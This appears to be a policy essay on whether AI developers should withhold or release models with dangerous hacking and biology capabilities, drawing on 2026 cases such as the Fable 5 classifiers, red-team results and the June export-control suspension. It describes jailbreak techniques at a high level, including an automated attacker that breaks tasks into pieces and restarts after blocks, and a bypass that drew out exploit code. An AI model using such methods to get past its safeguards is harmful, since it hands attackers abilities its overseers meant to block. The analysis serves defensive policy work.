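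The premise that capabilities spread seems well supported. Falling costs will let others build an equivalent model, but they may not publish it without safeguards. By August 2019 several groups could have published a full-size copy of GPT-2, and none had. Restraint by others can therefore extend the time available to build defences beyond what falling costs suggest, but a developer can't count on it.

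### How a society adapts

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its use, the first damage and the wider consequences. Withholding a model, or adding safeguards to it, acts on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later stages. People can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or more costly to attempt, defend against the uses that still occur, and remedy the damage when a defence fails.

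These correspond roughly to the terms of the formula H = N × p × D. The table's hacking examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and its biology examples come from Toner, who offers them as a sketch and not as expert recommendations.

| Type of adaptation | What it mainly reduces | Attack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Number of attempts (N) | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
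| Defend | Chance of success (p) | Using AI to find and patch flaws | Stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring |
| Remedy | Damage (D) | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

Because the terms multiply, no single measure has to be very effective. If each of the three measures cut its own term by 30%, expected harm would fall by about two thirds, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

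Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting. They recommend that companies release advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt, but warn that knowing about a risk may not be enough to prompt action. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms became widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested.

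In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner in preferring resilience to restriction. They object most to what they call extraordinary interventions by governments, which tend to restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. They argue that preventing the spread of AI would eventually require control over published weights, and perhaps over research. They add that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the effort, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

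The main historical example offered for this case is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long searched on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the fuzzers' development. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because fuzzers mostly find flaws, whereas Claude Mythos Preview's largest advance was in turning flaws into working attacks.

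A developer that voluntarily holds back its own model for a few months avoids most of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections, since it uses no government power. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that giving defenders time before a release can shift the advantage towards them. They disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about where most of the money and effort should go.

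### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model may delay some defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, options that a small hospital or a volunteer programmer usually lacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on this difference, for a developer deciding whether to publish a finished AI model's weights.

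He divides the people affected into three classes. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute while the developer withholds the model, and strip the safeguards from published weights. Opportunistic adversaries act only when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many independent organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems. A few large companies can't replace their local knowledge.

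The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start and then publish, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with almost none.

If the developer withholds the model, each class finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey gives each class a constant yearly rate, λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives everyone the model at once, so what a class gains by a given date is

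gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that class. His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, or about 1.43 years. They give the following results after one year. The last row assumes that opportunists find almost no substitutes by themselves.

| Class | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | Increase if it publishes |
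|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

Withholding a model causes a longer delay for whichever group, defenders or sophisticated adversaries, is slower to find substitutes. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

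Even when withholding mostly delays defenders, it can still be the better choice, because opportunists gain the most from publication. On security grounds alone, publication is better only if

v × G(defenders) > h₁ × G(sophisticated) + h₂ × G(opportunistic) + I

Here G is each class's gain, v is the protection defenders get from a unit of capability, h₁ and h₂ are the harm each kind of adversary does with it, and I is the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. Commey counts other benefits of publication, such as privacy and local control, separately. If sophisticated adversaries already have an equally good tool, their gain is zero. Withholding then makes sense only if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

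A head start works only if the selected defenders finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. The chance of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. In one of the paper's cases, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The chance of success is only 11%, and even an endless head start would not raise it above one in nine.

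Under the paper's main set of assumptions, which is much more favourable, defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and adversaries need a little over a year. A six-month head start then succeeds about 60% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%, but no head start, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time. Most of the protection comes early, which is a good argument for a limited delay when defenders are fast.

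When Commey weighs all the benefits and drawbacks under these assumptions, a head start of 1.72 years is slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third and publication with few safeguards last. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since he capped the head start at two years. He also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values he chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

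The paper's inputs are illustrative, so it can't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model. It is more useful for showing what a developer would need to find out. In its calculations, the benefits of wide access and the risks of controlled access affect the ranking at least as much as how fast rivals will catch up, which is what arguments about withholding usually focus on.

The results apply directly only to models with published weights. The calculation includes hosted access only as the restricted option, and it has no option for general release behind classifiers, as with Claude Fable 5. For such a model, it still matters who is delayed and how fast defenders work. But the loss from irreversibility is much smaller with hosted access, and adversaries can't delete the safeguards. If the safeguards work, defenders keep their head start after general release until attackers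 find an equivalent model without safeguards.

The same safeguards can prevent models from helping defenders. In July 2026, after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey reports that hosted models refused to help because the material contained real attack commands, and that the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. General release of a hosted model may therefore do little for security workers unless the developer also gives them a version with fewer safeguards.

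### Tying release to milestones

If the value of a head start depends on defenders installing protections, a date alone is a poor way to decide when it should end. Commey proposes milestones: tested patches, a stated set of protected systems, coverage of important open-source components, and support for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes. Anthropic set no such milestones when it announced Project Glasswing.

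A 2026 Axios article on GLM-5.3's hacking ability reports that Z.AI announced in advance how long it would hold back the model's weights, which was two weeks. That might be enough time to harden a model, but it gives the owners of vulnerable software very little time to fix it.

The software industry already combines a milestone with a deadline when disclosing flaws. Anthropic explains in its first update on Glasswing that researchers conventionally disclose a new flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first, so a slow supplier can't postpone disclosure forever. A developer could similarly promise to release a model when defenders have completed certain repairs, and to review the decision to withhold it on a fixed date if they have not. The date should probably not trigger release automatically, because an unprotected model could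 expose users to many flaws at once rather than one.

Commey also wants developers to write down the basis for the decision. They would state the period it covers, the groups of people affected, the access each group would likely have with and without release, and the evidence for how they would use it. They would also list events that would reopen the decision before the next generation of models. His examples are new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to install promised protections.

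These events affect the case for release differently. New foreign weights reduce what withholding can achieve, while the removal of safeguards is a reason for more caution about publishing weights. If defenders fail to install protections, they may need more time or may be wasting the time they have. A developer that lists such events should therefore say beforehand how each would affect its decision. Otherwise, it could later cite a missed milestone to justify whichever choice it preferred.

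### Software flaws and engineered pathogens

The case for withholding a model only while defences are built is fairly strong when the danger is hacking. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaws they need to repair, and a supplier can send a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. Once a machine has the patch, the attack no longer works on it, however widely the capability spreads.

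The slow work comes between finding a flaw and installing the patch. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers must test each fix for conflicts, and system administrators must test it again without interrupting their services. This testing matters because a faulty update can itself cause disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. Many systems go unpatched for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Ee and Kraprayoon think AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, so early access to a model can produce a backlog of unpatched flaws instead of protection.

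Defences against engineered pathogens are harder to build. They rely on physical factories, laboratories and stockpiles. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that these cannot grow as fast as computing, but that AI help for attackers might. Having a model that can suggest a dangerous change to a virus doesn't give defenders a vaccine, and a vaccine against one virus may not work against the next.

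Suppose, with invented figures, that on average a new set of biological defences takes five years to build and adversaries need two years to find an equivalent tool. Under the head-start formula, defenders would finish first only 29% of the time (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29), even if the developer never released its model. A successful biological attack could also do far more damage than most cyberattacks, so finishing late would matter more.

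Withholding a chatbot might not slow the most important biological tools. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks that pacing the most advanced language models would probably not forestall biological threats the way it would forestall cyber threats (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). Specialised design tools have improved quickly. For one comparable task, designing proteins that attach to a target, he says that about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. Anthropic's trial with biologists in June suggested that language models can make up for missing expertise. Withholding them may therefore still help, but the specialised tools would remain available.

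Attackers face physical obstacles too. Kaelber expects that people using AI will still need access to vital parts of the biological supply chain to manufacture viruses, and he thinks AI cannot yet invent a virus from scratch. He concludes that the most important defence is being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against attacks with or without AI.

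For biology, then, preparation has to start well before a developer finishes a dangerous model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that governments were underprepared for the hacking abilities of Mythos and should build ways of assuring biosecurity before a similar surprise in biology. A developer that waited until all the physical defences were ready might have to withhold its model for years, by which time others would probably have equivalents. In practice it would have to release the model and rely on blocking dangerous biological help.

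### Whether anyone will use the time, and for whom

The withholding period can end before the defences are ready. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reported in mid-2026 that attackers were exploiting publicly disclosed flaws, on average, less than a day after disclosure. The median time to fully repair flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack had risen from 32 days to 43. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws to them more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Under those conditions, withholding a model for a few more months might mainly add to the list of known, unrepaired flaws.

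Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the country's vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones and too few vulnerable elderly people took them. Many died when the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon conclude that defenders must use the time well, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm or whose products protect the most people. This is a good reply, since even unfinished work protects the organisations it has reached, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do when the time has run out. If attackers already have an equivalent model, continued withholding protects few people even though the defences aren't ready. The developer may then have to release its model with safeguards because withholding it no longer helps much, and not because the defences are ready, as it had hoped.

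Vetted access also tends to favour large organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first participants were mostly large American companies. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, by contrast, often have old systems and few security staff. Attackers used to lack the time to attack many of these places, but AI reduces the effort each attack takes. Restricted access may therefore widen the gap between the best-defended organisations and the weakest.

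Counting participants can exaggerate the problem, because a repair by Apple or the maintainers of Linux protects everyone who installs it. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest working through companies that already provide security or cloud services to thousands of smaller customers. But a supplier's patch can't help a hospital that can't install it, so Ee and Kraprayoon also want governments to pay for tools suited to such places and for engineers to deploy them. This would achieve much more than giving every hospital access to the model. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital equipment and networks.

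The most serious objection is that nobody may be responsible for building the defences while the model is withheld. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) describes relations between the US government and AI companies as a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went along. She adds that biology lacks even the information-sharing channels that exist for cyberattacks. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders. That is a start, but Aspen Digital found no public explanation of how it would check patches or help organisations that can't afford repairs.

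Ee and Kraprayoon answer by proposing a government-led effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Kapoor and Narayanan also want government investment, but they say it has been slow because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer that withholds a model and assumes that others will prepare.

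A developer may not mind if defenders gain nothing from the delay, because, as Commey points out, controlled access protects its revenue and its hold over customers either way. He wants developers to record who received access, how long each recipient took to install working protection, and how often safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work. Without these records, outsiders can't tell whether privileged access gave defenders a head start or protected no one.

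## Whether safeguards can make the same model safe to release

A developer that can't wait for defenders to finish their repairs can release its model with safeguards meant to keep users from reaching its dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, so anything that makes Fable 5 safer for the public has to come from the safeguards.

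Because the classifiers pass hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than that model did. That is true only if the classifiers also catch disguised requests. Anthropic also assumed that the help Opus 4.8 gives is acceptable, as it had already decided when it released that model.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5 without its safeguards to Opus 4.8. The results show what an attacker loses when the weaker model answers.

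| Test | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox, with its outer defences removed | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Stages completed in attacks on Chrome's code engine | 78% | 40% |
| Crashing fully patched open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The loss is very large for someone writing an exploit and small for someone reproducing a flaw that others have already described.

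### How the classifiers work

Anthropic screens every exchange with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden exchanges, on versions of those examples altered to resemble likely jailbreaks, and on attacks that other AI systems generated. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model carries out an attack by itself, because those would allow large-scale abuse.

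Automatic switching to Opus 4.8 is standard in Anthropic's apps. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a stated reason instead, unless they turn on automatic switching.

Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the Chrome test with the safeguards on and did not try to evade them. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests.

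Requests about biology and chemistry go through the same kind of system. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

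### Why they block harmless requests

A programmer checking a company's software for flaws and a criminal looking for a way in can send a model the same request. Anthropic therefore sorts requests by how much they favour attackers over defenders, and published the categories when Fable 5 returned in July.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aimed to block everything |
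| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Aimed to block everything |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Blocked a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Aimed to allow, with some mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and describes Fable 5's margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers probably reaches something harmless.

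The drawback is that most people the classifiers interrupt have done nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 in every million sessions are attempted attacks and that the classifiers interrupt 4% of sessions. Of the 40,000 sessions interrupted in every million, at least 39,900 would belong to people who were not attempting an attack.

Anthropic says the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a virologist or a security tester may trigger them all day, even if someone who plans holidays with Fable 5 never notices them. In most cases these specialists still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is much better than a refusal. But they could do the most good with the stronger model, and they pay the same price for it as everyone else.

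### What the tests before release found

A jailbreak attempt can fail because the safeguards worked or because the model wasn't capable of the task. To tell these apart, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Testers then tried to get a model with safeguards to do them. They looked especially for a universal jailbreak, which would unblock most or all hacking tasks.

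| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |
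| Trajectory Labs, a security firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, none universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |

Anthropic said in its launch post that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Nearly all of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8, which used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because each model needs its own. The bounty is therefore fairly good evidence about the classifier and weaker evidence about the whole system. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a serious attacker would want to do.

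The AI Security Institute's results are more worrying. Within a few hours, its experts got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete long attacks. They were still developing the method when Anthropic released the model. Another outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of its harmful questions. The contrast suggests that skill matters more than the number of attempts, and that resistance to published jailbreaks is a poor guide to resistance to new ones.

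The Institute warned against using the time it spent testing to compare Fable 5 with other models, but the outcomes give some idea of how they differ. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking question OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks.

Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, could break a task into small pieces and start again whenever it was blocked. It succeeded on 57% of tasks against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. An attacker who needed only Opus 4.8's abilities would therefore have more success attacking that model. Fable 5's classifiers mainly have to keep attackers from using the abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

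Anthropic says it expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It hopes to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it can detect and stop the attacker first. The evidence for release seems reasonably good by this standard, although the Institute had come close to testing the standard's limit before the launch. None of the evidence shows that users cannot reach the dangerous abilities.

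### The suspension of June 2026

Shortly after Fable 5's release on 9 June, an anonymous hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic disputed whether this counted as a jailbreak. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said the hacker had bypassed the model's own conversational refusals, which are separate from the classifiers. It also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere.

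A more consequential report came from researchers at Amazon, a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that this included people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not detail the security concern, but officials told the company that it involved a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

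Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Security teams that Anthropic had already vetted also lost access to Mythos 5.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

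The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The approval covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5. Officials lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version without hacking safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, which had them. This suggests that officials trusted the vetting of users more than the classifiers.

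By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time with a 99% block rate (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), but only about 10% of the time with a 99.9% rate. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice the attacker, and the company says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help. The block rate is for one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

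The new classifier also interrupted ordinary programming more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that some users found the model worse after its return, with more restrictions on code and blocks on basic biology questions.

### What the government, Anthropic and critics took it to show

According to CyberScoop, officials feared that people would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain access to the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous, and Amazon's report convinced them that this would happen soon. Lutnick later said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

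Anthropic thought the bypass showed almost nothing about those abilities. It said the technique had got the model to do only a borderline task within the safety margin, and that the result was routine defensive work. It objected that if every narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release one, since none could make a model perfectly resistant. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

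Most critics attacked the government's process. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and contrasted it with the administration's willingness to export advanced chips to China. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called it an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Some observers suspected the order was another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Others blamed the company. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said Anthropic had supplied the legal grounds for the order by describing its product like a weapon in its publicity.

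Anthropic has the better argument about this particular bypass. If a small, cheap model can produce the same code, taking Fable 5 off the market doesn't keep that code from attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but others can repeat it because they have access to the models.

The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss. Even a bypass that produces something harmless shows that someone got past a classifier, and the same method might reach further with more work, as the AI Security Institute's early method did. But to justify the shutdown, officials needed some evidence that Amazon's technique could be extended to the abilities that only Mythos-class models have, and they published none. If officials feared further jailbreaks, the remedy did not fit that worry very well either, because a classifier aimed at one technique would do little to prevent others. Independent testing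 is more useful for that. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### A four-part scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from zero, for a finding of no practical importance, to four, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four factors and add up the scores.

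- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it gets a zero overall and the assessment stops. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class.

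If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon bypass would score zero on the scale, since weaker models produced the same results. The scale would have given the two sides shared terms for discussing the bypass in June, but they might still have disagreed. Officials were worried about what later jailbreaks would unlock, and the scale measures only what a jailbreak has already unlocked.

Measuring capability gain means that safeguards are judged partly by comparison with rivals' models. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the result would have been serious. Doing the same today scores zero, Anthropic explains, "because the baseline moved" and every scanner now detects the flaw.

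Scoring jailbreaks by how much new help they give attackers is a sensible way to decide which to fix first, because those that add nothing can wait. But the scores are a poor measure of whether the world is getting safer, since a developer could report fewer serious jailbreaks every year while the total danger rose. Suppose another company publishes a model next year that writes exploits as well as Fable 5 can without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak that unlocked only that ability in Fable 5 would then score zero, although attackers would have far more help than they have now.

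### How Anthropic relaxed the safeguards

Anthropic narrowed its broad biology classifier only after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier.

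On 7 August it reported that the new version switched biology-related requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

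Questions on those subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no error rate for this. Readers can see how much more convenient the model became, but without that error rate they can't tell how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any.

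In September Anthropic relaxed the hacking safeguards with its next model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interruptions per session for programmers using the company's coding tool. Interruptions fell partly because the public could now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Requests to write exploits or test a system by breaking into it still went to an Opus model.

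Anthropic defends this change by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly report flaws. That is plausible, and the largest difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 was in writing exploits. But someone who finds a new flaw with Fable 5.1 can use another company's model to write the exploit, so the restriction will protect less as other models improve at writing exploits.

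Anthropic also loosened its monitoring. In September it announced that it would replace its 30-day storage of business customers' traffic with a system that left the data with the customer, who would also do any human review by default. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. These customers were probably not the most likely attackers, but someone using a stolen customer account would be harder to detect.

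### Vetted users and OpenAI's tiers

A classifier can check a request but not the sender's purpose, so developers have started to apply different safeguards to different users. Alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted biologists through a programme it developed with the US government, and planned to give more security workers access through a separate programme.

OpenAI built up a similar system during 2026. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February with automated identity checks for individuals and limited arrangements for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI later added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work that refuses fewer legitimate requests. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5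 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several exploits into one attack.

| Version | Who could use it | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
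| GPT-5.6 Sol | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer guardrails | Daybreak Blue members | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red members | 95% |

Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference to how the model responded to these requests, so most of the refusals evidently came from the model's own training. Defenders who needed this kind of help had to use a version that OpenAI had made more permissive.

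OpenAI then applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, after delaying it for more safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened the protections before releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Daybreak organisations received the model first and that paying customers were to follow within days. General users could have it review code for security, but OpenAI blocked them from using it to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. By then, both companies had concluded that they could let the public use a model while giving only selected people its full hacking abilities.

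Vetting restores much of the help that honest experts lose when classifiers block their requests, but a vetted employee can misuse access, and a criminal can steal an account. OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and services for their own customers. This helps small organisations that would never join Daybreak, but it means OpenAI is further removed from the people the model helps and depends more on its partners' checks.

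### Hosted models and published weights

No leading model yet resists every jailbreak. The UK government, summarising two years of tests by the AI Security Institute, reported that safeguards were improving but that testers could still find some way past every system's safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can at best show that jailbreaks are rare and narrow, and that it usually finds and fixes them quickly.

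How much protection safeguards give depends heavily on how quickly the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks. Suppose people find four universal jailbreaks a year and the developer closes each one after three days. Attackers could then reach the dangerous abilities on 12 days a year, or about 3% of the time. But if one group finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret for six months, that group has access for half the year. Monitoring therefore matters as much as the block rate, and a block rate of, say, 99% isn't enough to determine whether a release is safe.

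Despite its faults, the June suspension showed how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours, trained a new classifier in under three weeks and applied it to everyone at once. It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards. Fable 5's classifier is a separate program on Anthropic's computers, so someone running the weights at home could leave it out, along with the probe, the monitoring and the user vetting. Only the refusals trained into the model would remain, and fine-tuning can undo those.

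Even a hosted model's safeguards depend on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's capabilities in biology without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on Anthropic's argument for Fable 5. It has to show that the model would be acceptable even without safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. Mythos 5 would almost certainly fail this test today, given the damage Anthropic expects from an unprotected version.

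## How much time withholding buys and how defenders used it

Fable 5's safeguards don't stop anyone from using another developer's equally capable model. How long Anthropic's restrictions protect people therefore depends on its rivals, and the value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. Eight months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox and some other widely used programs are probably harder to attack. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has found still have no known fix, and there is no good evidence that the overall danger has fallen.

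### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

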